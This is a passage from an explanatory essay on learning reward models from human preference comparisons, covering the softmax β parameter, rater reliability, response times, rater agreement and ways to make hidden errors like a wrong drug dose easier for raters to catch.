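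Using the correct low β in the softmax rule makes hidden errors count for more, unlike a lower weight, which makes them count for less. This is because the program divides the log odds by β. If the two answers differ only in the dose, β = 0.06 turns log odds of 0.18 into the true penalty of 3. However, estimating the penalty for a wrong dose to within 1, with 95% confidence, takes about 4,200 comparisons, compared with 16 for the untidy layout.

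Singhal and colleagues adjusted the Bradley-Terry model for how well they expected each rater's feedback to match the rater's real preferences. Horter and colleagues describe this approach as estimating difficulty from signals such as time spent, or from a model's predictions. Where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models placed more weight on factual accuracy than existing methods did, as one would expect if hidden errors had been penalized too little.

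Using a separate β for each comparison still fails when an obvious quality conflicts with a hidden one. With β = 0.06, the softmax rule predicts that 54% of raters will choose an untidy answer with the right dose over a tidy answer with the wrong one. Only 43% do, because raters can judge the layout but are unreliable about the dose.

A better model would assume that 10% of raters know about the wrong dose and 90% compare only the layout. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modeling evaluators' beliefs to interpret their feedback. A developer could plant errors in some answers to estimate how many raters notice them.

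### A β for each rater

Giving each rater a β is easier, because a developer can compare raters who judged the same answers. If two raters have the same values but one has log odds twice as large, that rater's β is twice as high. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method includes a β for each rater. But a rater's β doesn't indicate which comparisons are hard, and all the raters may struggle with the same ones.

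Estimating raters' reliability from how often they agree with each other can also penalize experts. Suppose a pharmacist notices every wrong dose and so chooses the untidy but correct answer 92% of the time. The pharmacist will agree with an ordinary rater on 44% of these comparisons, while two ordinary raters will agree on 51%. A program that gives more weight to raters who agree with others would therefore give the pharmacist less weight than the ordinary raters.

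Developers cannot always solve the problem by removing a few careless raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* measured how inconsistent raters were in a dataset of judgments about harm. Inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, with no separate group of bad raters.

### Response times and agreement

Response times are another possible signal, and recording them takes almost no effort. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times help a program learn when preferences are strong but add little when preferences are weak. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) developed a training method that limits the harm from errors in the model of response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proved that the kind of reward model it studies cannot always adapt to new types of rater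 from choices alone, but can if it also has response times.

The proof assumes that, apart from random noise, only the value gap affects how fast evidence builds up. If difficulty makes evidence build up a quarter as fast, a hard comparison with a gap of 1 produces the same choices and response times as an easy one with a gap of 0.25.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) make a weaker assumption in *ResponseRank*. They rank each rater's comparisons by speed and treat faster choices as stronger preferences, without specifying how much stronger. In simulations, their method matched the standard one with 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, a dataset of real comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, response times did not help. The researchers suggest that the raters' other tasks, such as giving reasons for their choices, obscured the connection between speed and strength of preference.

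Agreement between raters worked better than response times, raising the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. But agreement, like response time, cannot distinguish a hard comparison from one between equally good answers. Raters split almost evenly over the wrong dose, so this method would treat avoiding it as a weak preference.

### Making comparisons easier

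Developers can also try to make the choice easier, though a checklist may not help. When the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study scored documents against detailed criteria, they gave the better document a higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and took more than twice as long as when they compared two documents directly. The criteria may not have matched the differences between the documents well.

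Jain and colleagues had more success showing raters evidence. They accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and asked human raters about the other 280 sentences. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. When raters could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict, accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation made them rely on the AI too much. The evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice, so a developer would have to keep measuring how hard the task is for its raters.
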